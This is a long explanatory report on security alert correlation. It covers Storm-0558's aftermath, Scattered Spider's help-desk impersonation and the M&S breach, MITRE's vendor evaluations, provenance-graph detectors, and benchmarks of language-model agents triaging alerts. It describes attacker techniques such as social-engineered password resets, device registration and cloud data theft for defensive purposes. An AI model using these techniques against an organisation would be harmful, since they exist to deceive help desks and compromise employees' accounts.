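By September 2023, Microsoft let customers with cheaper licences record the MailItemsAccessed event without paying for the premium add-on, although some had to change their settings first (Redmond, 2023, *Enable the MailItemsAccessed Event for Exchange Online Mailboxes*). The Board wanted the whole industry to go further by logging all access to customers' business data, providing the logs free and keeping them for at least six months.

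State's idea has also spread. detection.fyi's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* is a ready-made rule that cites the CISA advisory, so a small organisation no longer has to write its own. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has shown users of its own email service how to build a similar alert. The ready-made rule is easy to copy, but it is labelled "Noise: Medium", and every organisation that installs it needs someone who knows which applications should be accessing its mailboxes and has time to check the alerts.

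Changes to key handling took longer. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its token-signing keys into dedicated hardware and automated their replacement. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, says the company had also moved its consumer signing service to machines with stronger isolation, and links these changes to the routes the company suspects Storm-0558 used.

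The interpretation gap has been slower to close, because it could recur wherever a team checks tokens with its own code. TechTarget reported in 2024 that Microsoft's standard libraries checked 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for the company's own applications. The share reached 90% in April 2025 and, according to Microsoft, was above 94% by that November. The company also said it had introduced checks against stored token records, with "high coverage for critical tokens", but gave no percentage.

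Nearly all of these figures are Microsoft's own. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its foundations, but he was writing only weeks after the review. In April 2025 Microsoft was working towards 28 security objectives. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three have reached their target and three are close.

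Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company now runs more than 350 detections on its own infrastructure and has been shifting from signatures towards comparing activity with normal behaviour, the approach State's analysts took. Microsoft has also built a system of several AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings, network layout and running state together to find weaknesses that a review of any one layer would miss. The missing scope check was such a weakness, because the library and the mail system each looked sound to the people who maintained them. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so few were false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how many such weaknesses the agents overlook.

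## Help-desk intrusions and the MITRE test across identity, cloud and endpoints

Scattered Spider, a criminal group that extorts money from large companies, often gets past a login system by phoning the IT help desk, whereas Storm-0558 needed a stolen signing key to get past Microsoft's. Scattered Spider's intrusions can then move through identity and cloud services to a company's own servers, so defenders have to follow one intruder across several domains.

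### From a phone call to the servers

*Scattered Spider* (2023, expanded July 2025), an advisory by the FBI and other agencies in the US, Canada, Australia and Britain, describes the group's usual methods. Members first collect an employee's personal details from social media, leaked databases and business websites. They then make a series of calls to learn what a caller has to supply for a password reset and to gather whatever is missing. Finally, a member poses as the employee and persuades the help desk to reset the password, move the second login factor to another phone, or both.

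Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens most applications, so one successful call to the help desk can give intruders access to email, file storage and cloud accounts. The intruders register their own devices for future logins and install remote-support programs that IT departments also use. They search shared files for stored passwords and backups. They copy data out of the company's cloud account and sometimes create new virtual servers there, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. In recent cases they may also have encrypted the machines that host a company's virtual servers, although the FBI's information on this comes from third parties.

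The table lists these stages with the teams typically responsible for them in a large company. The division of work varies between firms.

| Stage | Team responsible | Available record | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller obtains a new password and moves the second factor | Help desk, often a contractor | Help-desk ticket | A forgotten password and a new phone |
| The intruder signs in | Identity team | Login service: correct password and code, new device | The same new phone |
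| The intruder searches shared files | Administrators of the file service | Cloud log: a valid account opened documents | Someone starting a new project |
| The intruder installs a remote-support program | Endpoint team | EDR: a legitimate program started | IT support |
| The intruder creates a server and copies data | Cloud team | Cloud log: an administrator added a server | Extra capacity |
| The intruder encrypts the servers | Server team | Systems stop working | None |

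A login detector might flag the new device. But an analyst who investigates may find a ticket from a few minutes earlier, where the help desk recorded that the employee had a new phone. Joining the two records makes the intrusion look more innocent, because the ticket repeats the caller's lie. Even a cleverer analyst, human or machine, couldn't learn the truth from these two records alone. Someone has to contact the real employee through a channel the caller doesn't control.

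Resets of this kind are rare enough to check one by one, unlike odd sign-ins. If a company has 50,000 users and each needs a reset every two years, it handles about 70 a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person just under six hours a day. Calling the number on file isn't always safe, because the group has persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers. Asking the employee's manager would be safer.

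Scattered Spider also interferes with hand-offs. The FBI found that its members often search a victim's email and chat for signs that staff have noticed them, and frequently join conference calls about the response. An analyst who warns the cloud team over the company's chat system may therefore also alert the intruder.

### Marks and Spencer, April 2025

The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) suffered an attack that resembles this pattern. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described it to MPs three months later in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He did not confirm that Scattered Spider was responsible. M&S relied on its security advisers, who identify attackers by their methods. It believed that DragonForce, a ransomware operation, had taken part. The FBI lists DragonForce's ransomware as the type Scattered Spider has used most recently.

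The intruders got in on Thursday 17 April by impersonating a specific person whose details they had. A third party was involved, but Norman did not name it or say whether a help desk had been deceived. His remark that they did more than turn up and ask for a password change suggests that one had been.

Late on the afternoon of Saturday 19 April, during the Easter weekend, M&S realised that someone was in its systems. Its crisis team met at ten that night. The company says it has traced the intruders' complete path, but it shared the details only with the authorities. It has not made public which tool or person raised the alarm, or how the intruders moved between systems. The delay of about two days matches the State Department's in 2023.

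The hand-off inside M&S seems to have worked far better than Target's. Managers met within hours and decided to shut systems down rather than wait for the attackers to do it. More than half of the company's systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Still, M&S had to suspend online shopping for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). M&S estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

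The shutdown was so costly partly because M&S's systems, some of them old, were closely connected. Norman said this made it harder to confine an intruder to one part of the network. He advised other companies to keep a rigorous map of how their systems connect, what each server holds and who has access. Such a map gives a crisis team a better chance of shutting down only the systems an intruder can reach. A similar inventory would have explained the harmless scans in the study by Moosmann and colleagues.

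The hand-off was slower outside the company. The police referred M&S first to the West Yorkshire force, then to London's Metropolitan Police and finally to the National Crime Agency. Nick Folland, the company's general counsel, thought this had taken several days and perhaps weeks, but he attributed it to a changing situation and did not complain. M&S also passed details of the attack to the National Cyber Security Centre so that it could warn other retailers.

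### MITRE's imitation of Scattered Spider

M&S has kept its technical findings private, but a laboratory test shows in more detail what security products record when an attacker behaves like Scattered Spider. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government research centres, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each year its staff copy the methods of real groups to test security products. For the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. This round was the first to include attacks inside a cloud service.

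Eleven companies took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. That was down from 19 in 2024 and 30 in 2023, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). The most prominent absentees, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, all said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that his team didn't always get the difficulty right. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, said the tests had turned into "vendor theater".

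Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) describes the Scattered Spider scenario from a participant's point of view. The attack began with an email that led an employee to a fake login page, where the attacker captured her password and login session. The attacker registered a device with the single sign-on system, connected to a computer on the company's network and opened a network diagram on a shared drive. The attacker also used the stolen session to enter the company's Amazon cloud account without signing in again at the identity service. From there the attacker sent commands to the company's machines, created an administrator account and a new virtual server, and copied files to an outside storage account.

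One step shows why a single log may not be enough. Amazon's cloud log recorded that someone had sent a command to several machines, but by default it hid the command's contents. Endpoint software on those machines recorded the contents. Sophos could combine the two records because its product collected both, and a rule could probably match them by machine and time.

Two features of the setup helped the defenders. The test environment automatically installed Sophos's endpoint software on the attacker's new server, which would have been a gap in coverage at a company without automatic installation. MITRE also started the attack with an email rather than the phone call, which security tools don't normally monitor.

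### What the products detected

For each step of an attack, MITRE records whether a product picked up anything and how informative the result was. It doesn't rank or score products. Only results in the top two categories give an analyst an alert that explains what the attacker was trying to do and by what technique. A product can also log raw activity without raising an alert, and a vendor that counts this as detection will report a much higher figure.

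*EDR und XDR*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, counted a step as detected only if the detection fell into the top two categories and the vendor had not first changed the product's settings. By that standard, three of the eleven products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps with no false alarms. The median product detected 33 steps, and the weakest detected 10.

The products detected a median of 34% of steps (21 of 62) in the Scattered Spider scenario, compared with 68% (19 of 28) in the Mustang Panda scenario, which relied more on malware. One product detected 23 of the 28 Mustang Panda steps but raised no alert of the required quality in the Scattered Spider scenario. A buyer who saw only its overall total would miss this difference.

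Other accounts report higher detection rates. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) notes that several participants claimed 100% detection, and Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) puts the average at almost 100%. The figures probably differ because the sources define detection differently. The stricter count is more useful here because an analyst needs to understand what happened from the alert itself.

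A low count may reflect gaps in a product's coverage rather than a failure to connect events. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from Forrester, an analyst firm that advises buyers, points out that vendors entered different combinations of tools. A product with no cloud or identity component would miss the steps in those areas, however well it connected the rest. Forrester also found that many products didn't cover unmanaged devices, such as a contractor's laptop without the company's endpoint software.

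The way products presented their alerts is better evidence about correlation. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. In the previous year's test, one product generated more than a million alerts over three scenarios. Forrester says a low count doesn't necessarily mean a product missed more, because vendors increasingly combine related alerts into one case. ESET argues that missing a minor step needn't weaken protection if the main steps stand out. ESET has an interest in that view, but it is plausible, since an analyst can stop an intruder without reading about every file the intruder opened.

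At least in a laboratory, then, some commercial products could already record a cross-domain attack almost completely, and some could present it as a few cases, both without human-level general AI.

MITRE had also planned to test whether products could stop an attacker from changing which outside login services a company trusts. An attacker who controls a trusted service can sign in as any employee, and Scattered Spider has used this method. MITRE dropped the test because it was hard to tell the malicious change from legitimate administration. A more intelligent reader of the same logs might have had the same trouble. The company would need to record which changes it had approved and give the detector access to that record.

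Products that automatically block suspicious activity can also block harmless activity. In a test with only harmless activity, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it.

### An open-book test

MITRE names the attack groups months in advance, so the vendors behind these results knew whom they would face. The groups' methods are in MITRE's public catalogue, and vendors can adjust their products before and during the test. IT-Administrator quotes a marketing manager at Exabeam, another security company, describing a "MITRE Mode" with settings that nobody would use in normal operation. Field Effect (2026), which took part in the 2026 round, by its own account makes no adjustments for particular scenarios.

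The test network was also much tidier than most real ones, with no old systems, terminal servers or lists of exceptions that had grown over years. Norman said M&S's mix of old and new systems made it harder to confine an intruder, so a product that does well in MITRE's laboratory might do worse at a company like M&S.

The test also didn't put a SOC under normal pressure. Nobody had to find the alerts among thousands of others or get permission to act on them, so a product could have detected every step at Target and still left the hand-off gap open. A poor result is more informative than a good one. If a product misses a known attacker's actions after its maker has had months to prepare, its ordinary settings are unlikely to catch them.

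MITRE announced a common scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for its 2026 round, which may make misleading percentages harder to advertise. MITRE does not appear to have published results by early October. SE Labs, a British testing company, has started a rival programme called PIVOT with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Its testers follow each attack to the end and distinguish products that only detected the attacker from those that stopped the attack before serious harm. Poireault reports that testing began in July and that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

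### Do intruders need gaps between tools?

Intrusions that cross several domains are hard to count because victims often don't report them. M&S had reason to believe that two major attacks on large British companies had gone unreported in the four months before Norman's testimony. The published cases may also overrepresent unusual methods. An intruder may succeed without exploiting any gap between tools if a password is weak, an account has more access than its owner needs, or a server lacks a security update.

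Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It reports findings from Picus Labs, which ran simulated attacks on working company networks in the first half of 2026. Security controls blocked 69% of the attackers' actions overall, but only 37% when an automated attacker started from inside the network. The networks were not a random sample of companies, and Picus has a commercial interest in showing that defences need this kind of testing.

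Some of the failures occurred within a single domain. Defences blocked one well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when it used its most familiar method, but only 3% of the time when it read passwords from the Windows registry, a database of system settings. Linking endpoint alerts to cloud alerts would not fix an endpoint product that fails to recognise the theft.

In the same findings, defences blocked network exploration, such as listing shared folders, only about 10% of the time. Employees list folders too, so this is a context gap, and blocking more exploration might stop them from working.

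They did much better against actions that run programs or move between machines, blocking 85–90% of them. Suppose an intruder has to explore the network, read passwords from the registry and then move to another machine, with one attempt at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.10 to 0.15, or about 9–13%. Nearly all the protection comes from blocking the last step, and none of it requires correlation. But a real intruder can try again after a failure and can choose quieter methods.

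Scattered Spider can get round this protection with phone calls. An intruder who signs in to a cloud service with an employee's password and a newly registered phone may not need to run a suspicious program. Good basic security stops many intruders when they do something easy to detect, so those who get further are more likely to have valid logins. Their actions make sense only when someone reads the records from different tools together.

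Defenders facing the same kind of attacker can also get very different results. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported on exercises in which CISA staff played the attackers at two infrastructure organisations. The staff gained control of the systems that manage accounts and computers at both, but only one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to show how common either result is.

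M&S fits both explanations. It had two-factor login and password controls, and had tripled its security staff to 80 in about three years. But around 50,000 people worked on its systems, and Norman thought a company of that size should assume that someone will get in. A stricter identity check might have kept these intruders out, and better separation between systems might have reduced the cost of the shutdown. Faster correlation could have saved at most the two days before M&S noticed the intruders, though by Norman's account much of the damage was done before they revealed themselves.

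## Provenance graphs: special-purpose software that links events

Some products in MITRE's test presented a whole intrusion as a handful of cases. The simplest way to group alerts like this is with a SIEM rule that links alerts that share an account or machine and fall within a set period.

### Matching names and times

In the clerk's case, a rule with a 24-hour window would have linked her odd sign-in to the night-time download if both had raised alerts. An intruder may well take as long as a month, but a longer window also links more alerts that coincide by chance. With the two independent detectors from the earlier calculation, about three innocent accounts a month will set off both on the same day, while nearly 90 will set off both at some point in the month. In *HOLMES*, Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) argue that SIEM systems often lack the precision to connect steps on different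 machines weeks or months apart, because they rely on readily available clues such as timestamps.

A rule also has to match different identifiers that belong to the same person. Software links the clerk's email address to her account number in the login service through the staff directory, and links the temporary token in the cloud log to the same account through the login service's list of issued tokens. To link a network address, it also needs a record of which laptop was using that address at the time. These are routine database queries, but they fail if nobody has kept the lookup tables for long enough.

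A shared data format removes some of the work of linking tools. If ten tools each use their own format, linking every pair directly takes 45 translations, while converting them all to a shared format takes ten. Milajerdi and colleagues' detection system, HOLMES, converts events from Windows, Linux and FreeBSD into one format, so one rule can cover an action that the three systems name differently. A shared format doesn't solve the identity problem, though, because two tools may both have a field called "user" that holds an email address in one and an account number in the other.

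### From a log to a graph

Operating systems can also record how one event led to another. Their audit logs list which program started which, what files each program read or wrote, and what connections it opened. Bates and Hassan (2019) report in *Can Data Provenance Put an End to the Data Breach?* that such logs were enough to reconstruct the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. They saw this as a sign that software could use the same logs to protect systems during an attack.

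In *SoK*, Inam, Chen and colleagues advocate the provenance graph, which they describe as a dependency graph, built from the audit log entry by entry, that shows the history of what a system did. Each process (a running program), file and network connection becomes a node, and each log entry becomes an arrow that follows the flow of data or control. An arrow runs from a process to a file it wrote or a program it started, and from a file to the process that read it.

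Suppose the clerk had opened an infected spreadsheet instead of a false login page. The spreadsheet starts a command shell, a program that runs scripted commands, and the shell steals the payroll file. The table shows the resulting graph. The last column gives invented figures for the share of each program's past actions of the same type that involved the same kind of file, program or address.

| Event | Arrow in the graph | Past frequency |
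|---|---|---|
| 1. The email program saves an invoice | Email program → invoice | 0.5 |
| 2. The spreadsheet program opens it | Invoice → spreadsheet program | 0.4 |
| 3. The spreadsheet program starts a command shell | Spreadsheet program → shell | 0.001 |
| 4. The shell reads the payroll file | Payroll file → shell | Not scored here |
| 5. The shell starts a file-transfer program | Shell → transfer program | 0.5 |
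| 6. The transfer program sends data to a rarely used outside address | Transfer program → address | 0.01 |
| 7. The transfer program saves a new program from that address | Transfer program → new program | Not scored here |

An endpoint detector raises an alert at event 6. The software traces the arrows backwards, using only earlier events, since a later event can't have been a cause. The trace leads through the shell and the spreadsheet program to the emailed invoice that began the attack. On the way it finds the payroll file, so the analyst knows what may have been stolen. Tracing forwards from the alert leads to the new program, which someone will have to remove.

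A provenance graph can link two events whether they are five minutes or five weeks apart, as long as the log still exists. It leaves out other activity on the same laptop unless data or control passed between that activity and the attack.

### Scoring a path by its rarity

The graph explains an alert but doesn't show whether it is worth an analyst's time. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, used rarity to decide. Their program, NoDoze, takes alerts from an existing detector, traces each one in both directions and scores the paths it finds. The frequency of an event is

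*M* = times this source did this to this destination / times this source did this to any destination

and for a path of several events

regularity = product of (*IN* × *M* × *OUT*) over all events

anomaly score = 1 − regularity

*IN* is a value for the source of each event, and *OUT* is a value for its destination. For a process, *IN* is the share of days on which it gained no new incoming connections, and *OUT* is the share on which it gained no new outgoing ones. Files and network addresses get preset values, which are low for programs and known malicious addresses.

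With *IN* and *OUT* set to 1, the path from the invoice to the alert has a regularity of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.000001. A scheduled backup might also send data to a rarely used address and set off the same detector. If its five events have frequencies of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, its path has a regularity of 0.0005. The two alerts look equally unusual in isolation, but the path behind the theft is 500 times less regular, so it ranks first. The difference comes entirely from the spreadsheet program starting a shell, an event that raised no alert.

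Multiplication makes long paths look more suspicious than short ones, so NoDoze applies a correction for length. It also counts an event only once per machine per day. Otherwise an intruder could make an action look ordinary by repeating it thousands of times.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze for five days on 191 computers in regular use at NEC Labs America, with 50 simulated attacks mixed in. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 were true. With its threshold set to keep every true alert, NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms, leaving about 50. The estimated saving of 90 working hours assumes an analyst spends 20 minutes on each false alarm.

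In one simulation, a dishonest employee's script stole designs for unreleased apps while starting harmless processes to set off false alerts. Only one of the four resulting alerts was real, and NoDoze ranked it first because copying an archive to a file server and then sending it outside the company had never happened there.

In the test, filtering raised the share of alerts that were real from about 14% to half. If only 1% are real to begin with, as in the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, removing 84% of the false alarms raises the share to about 6%, which is useful but still leaves an analyst with mostly false alerts. Hassan and colleagues also chose the threshold knowing which alerts were real, whereas a SOC would have to set it from past cases. NoDoze can't recover an attack that the underlying detector missed, and it wasn't designed for an intruder who uses only sequences of events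 that are normal in the company.

### HOLMES and the DARPA exercises

HOLMES looks for the stages of an attack instead of rare events. It matches the log against patterns from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and assigns each match to one of seven stages, from the first compromise to the clean-up. For most later stages, a match counts only if the graph connects it to an earlier compromise. Reading a password file, for example, counts as reconnaissance if the process that read it can be traced to one that received data from an untrusted address.

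Each stage receives a severity value, from 1 if it is absent to 10 if it is critical. HOLMES raises these values to powers between 1.1 and 1.7, with later stages weighted more heavily, and multiplies them. One attack began when a user visited a malicious website. It had a critical first compromise, a moderate foothold, high-severity reconnaissance and data theft, and a moderate clean-up, so its score was

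10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6 × 6^1.7 ≈ 1.16 million

The test data came from Transparent Computing, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in which professional testers attacked prepared computers. In nine attack scenarios on seven machines, the lowest attack score was 608 and the highest score for harmless activity was 338. The developers could therefore set a threshold between the two, but only after seeing the scores.

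A two-week live exercise was a fairer test because Milajerdi and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1,378 without knowing what the attackers planned. They report no missed attacks. HOLMES raised some false alarms when administrators logged in remotely from addresses it treated as untrusted, but none during a further two weeks of harmless activity. The higher threshold would have missed the attack that scored 608, which was incomplete and did no damage, but a SOC would want to know about an intruder at that stage.

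DARPA's exercises gave researchers a complete log in which they know which events belong to an attack, which they rarely have. But the testers had installed vulnerable software on the machines in advance and generated the everyday activity themselves. A working company produces a much wider range of unusual but harmless activity.

### From 58,096 alerts to 681 graphs

*Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) presents RapSheet, which works on the output of a commercial product, Symantec's EDR software. The Symantec software ran for a week on 34 computers used by a development team, while testers attacked three of them. With 67 rules for ATT&CK techniques switched on, it raised 58,096 alerts, and only 1.9% were related to the attacks. Many of the rules describe things that ordinary programs also do, such as deleting a file.

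RapSheet linked alerts that shared a chain of causes and produced 681 graphs, five of which showed attacks. It then scored each graph by the longest series of alerts that followed the usual order of an attack. An intruder who adds irrelevant steps doesn't lower this score, because the software ignores alerts that are out of sequence. At a threshold that kept all five attacks, about 15 false graphs remained, so an analyst would have had about 20 graphs to read in a week, which one person could manage. The sample is small, though, and three of the five attacks were versions of the same one.

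RapSheet also addresses the problem of deleted logs. By default, Symantec's product set aside one gigabyte for logs on each computer, enough for a couple of days or perhaps a week, and then overwrote the oldest events. RapSheet discards only events that can't connect one alert to another. This removed an average of 63% of the arrows, so the same space could hold about 2.7 times as much history. If an attack step raises no alert, however, the software may delete a link that a later investigation needs. The developers reply that EDR rules are deliberately broad and miss few steps.

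They also criticised the earlier systems, HOLMES and NoDoze. HOLMES kept every log indefinitely and used only 16 rules, which its developers had written, so its results may not apply to a commercial EDR product. NoDoze scores one path at a time and can miss an attack that spreads over several. Both systems learn what is normal from past activity, so an intruder might be able to distort that baseline gradually.

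### What companies found

*Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of ten technical managers on provenance graphs. They worked at companies that make or use EDR software, most of them Chinese. All ten considered provenance graphs more effective than conventional EDR, and four had already adopted them. Their main objection was running costs. One manager had tried the technique for a customer with 1,200 computers, but each computer needed 800 megabytes of the server's memory, and the server ran out after 40 computers. All 1,200 would have needed nearly a terabyte.

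Dong and colleagues then ran HOLMES and two other published systems, ProvDetector and UNICORN, on data from more than 300 computers at schools, factories, research institutes and healthcare providers. They compared the results with limits based on what security staff had told them.

| System | Alerts per computer per day | Average nodes in an alert's graph | Server memory per computer |
|---|---|---|---|
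| Acceptable limit | Under 0.1 | Under 50 | Under 20 MB |
| HOLMES | 12.1 | 81 | 84 MB |
| ProvDetector | 56.3 | 5 | 240 MB |
| UNICORN | 0.13 | 17,853 | 219 MB |

UNICORN came close to the limit on alerts, but it returned the whole graph each time, so the analyst still had to find the attack in it. ProvDetector returned tiny graphs, but far too many of them. HOLMES would have produced about 3,600 alerts a day across 300 computers, although it raised none during two attack-free weeks in its developers' own test. Some of that difference may be because Dong and colleagues rebuilt HOLMES from its published description.

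Dong and colleagues estimate that adding NoDoze's filtering to HOLMES would leave 1.94 alerts per computer per day, or about 580 for 300 computers. If each alert takes five minutes and each analyst spends six hours a day on triage, that would require eight analysts, compared with about 50 without the filter. A hospital with 300 computers is unlikely to employ eight. Dong and colleagues think developers could get closer to the limit by combining several filters, discarding irrelevant events on each computer before sending them, and moving older events from memory to disk.

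Provenance methods can also be slow. Adam Bates, who worked on both NoDoze and RapSheet, co-wrote *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024), which presents an alternative based on clustering and fast search. The paper says that provenance methods can take over a minute to inspect one alert. At the research centre with 24,000 alerts a day, that would keep about 17 computers busy around the clock if each handled one alert at a time. A large organisation can afford this, but it is wasteful if a faster filter can dismiss most of the alerts first.

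DeepCASE skips the causal graph altogether. It groups similar sequences of security events so that an operator can review them together.

*How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026), to which Bates also contributed, questions how well the laboratory results transfer. Most academic work uses detailed logs from Linux and similar systems. Windows produces much noisier graphs, and commercial EDR products record less detail, so tracing is harder on the computers and data that many companies have.

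### Where the graph stops

Graphs grow too large mainly because some programs run for a long time. If a browser stays open all day, the software can't determine which website a file came from, so it links the file to every site visited earlier. In a simulated attack with the WannaCry ransomware, ordinary tracing from one alert produced a graph with 5,948 nodes. NoDoze reduced it to 19 nodes by keeping only the most unusual paths, while preserving the steps of the attack. But in two of the ten attacks examined this way, its settings removed part of the attack trail.

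Tracing events beyond the organisation's own computers is harder. RapSheet traced each machine separately. Its developers say that software could join two machines' graphs at the network connection between them, as earlier research had done, and score the combined graph in the same way. This works if both machines keep a log. When data goes to a cloud service, the provider holds the log for its side, and the customer usually sees accounts and tokens instead of processes and files. The software then has to match identities again, with the difficulties described above.

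Tracing on an organisation's own computers would therefore have missed both the clerk's original intrusion and Storm-0558's reading of the State Department's mail. Provenance graphs are better suited to attacks that run programs on an organisation's own computers, and the products in MITRE's test also detected those attacks best.

Models of normal behaviour also go out of date. NoDoze's frequencies came from ten days of activity, and its formula gives a path a regularity of zero if any event in it has never happened before, however ordinary the rest. If a company installs a new accounting program, innocent alerts involving it could rise to the top of the list until the counts include it. Users can update the counts periodically, but the activity of an intruder already in the system then becomes part of the baseline. RapSheet avoids this problem by using rules instead of a learned baseline,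 but people have to write and maintain them.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. NoDoze, RapSheet, HOLMES and DeepCASE all follow a fixed procedure, so they can't choose to look for more evidence when a case remains unclear. Tsegai and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they are developing language-model agents that choose what to fetch, but the objection is sound. In the backup example, the deciding fact might be that the company signed a contract with a new storage supplier last week. No arrow in the graph leads to that contract. A programmer could make the software check the purchasing records every time, but someone would have to think of it beforehand. An analyst who had never seen such a case could ask the purchasing department.

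## Language-model agents tested as alert investigators

Language-model agents don't have to follow a fixed procedure. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, distinguishes an agent from a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one response. An agent is a model connected to tools. It works in a loop, reading the evidence so far, choosing an action such as a search, running it, and using the result to choose the next one.

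In the clerk's case, an agent starting from the odd sign-in could search for earlier sign-ins from the same device and find none. It could then check her recent email and find a link that a stranger sent three minutes before the sign-in, without needing a rule for that sequence. But the agent has to decide when it has enough evidence, and if it stops too early it may close an alert about a real attack.

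### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test how well agents make that judgement. They took public logs from a staged attack, with labels marking which events belonged to it, and replayed four days of them into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh's rules raised alerts on both the attack and everyday activity. The researchers sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless.

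Each investigation began with a single alert. The agent could search for related alerts, look up events that mentioned a particular user or address, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It then had to escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it. An earlier test, SIABench, supplied selected evidence along with each alert, so it did not measure whether an agent could find the relevant evidence itself.

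The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that was already old when they published. The table's figures for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other totals in the paper.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) |
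| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, after which the model criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, after which the model writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

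The paper's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that are real) with recall (the share of real alerts that the agent escalates):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

or, in counts,

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

A perfect agent has an F1 of 1. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low. Direct-Prompt caught 134 attack alerts, missed 91 and raised one false alarm, which gives an F1 of 268 / (268 + 1 + 91), or 0.744. It was the simplest of the five approaches and scored highest. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and scored 0.371.

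### Why the agents closed real alerts

The clearest pattern in the investigation records is that ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attack alerts far more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or used the wrong name. None of the five approaches included a check for such mistakes.

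Across all five, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving a single record. Of these, 211 (18.4%) came from the attack, almost exactly the share of attack alerts in the whole sample. As a group, these dismissals were therefore no better than closing alerts at random. They still looked successful because more than four in five were correct, but only because most alerts in the sample did not come from the attack.

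The risk of dismissing an attack alert rose as empty searches accumulated. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search found something and 11.9% after two empty searches. This is a correlation, and some alerts may have been hard to investigate whatever the agent did. Empty searches also can't explain every mistake, because the other 391 misses came after at least one search had returned something.

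Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but spoiled 132. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the agent only reinterpreted evidence it already had. Four of the five approaches also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

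The approaches often missed different alerts. Only 26 attack alerts were missed by all five, so a SOC that ran all five and escalated any alert that at least one flagged would have missed 11.6% of attack alerts and sent its analysts 143 harmless alerts. The F1 of that combination is about 0.70, slightly below that of Direct-Prompt alone.

### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent system, AIDA, to address these failures. It divides an investigation among four components that share a ledger, which they can add to but not delete from.

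The Strategist is a language model that decides what evidence to look for. It can request up to five searches, then must commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it. The Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches. It retries failed searches and records them separately from searches that found nothing.

The Adversary, another model, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't start from the same assumptions. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important facts that are missing. The Judge, also a model, weighs the verdict against the challenge and either decides or orders another round of searching, with a limit of three rounds. Its instructions set a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating one. To close an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence of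 a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation.

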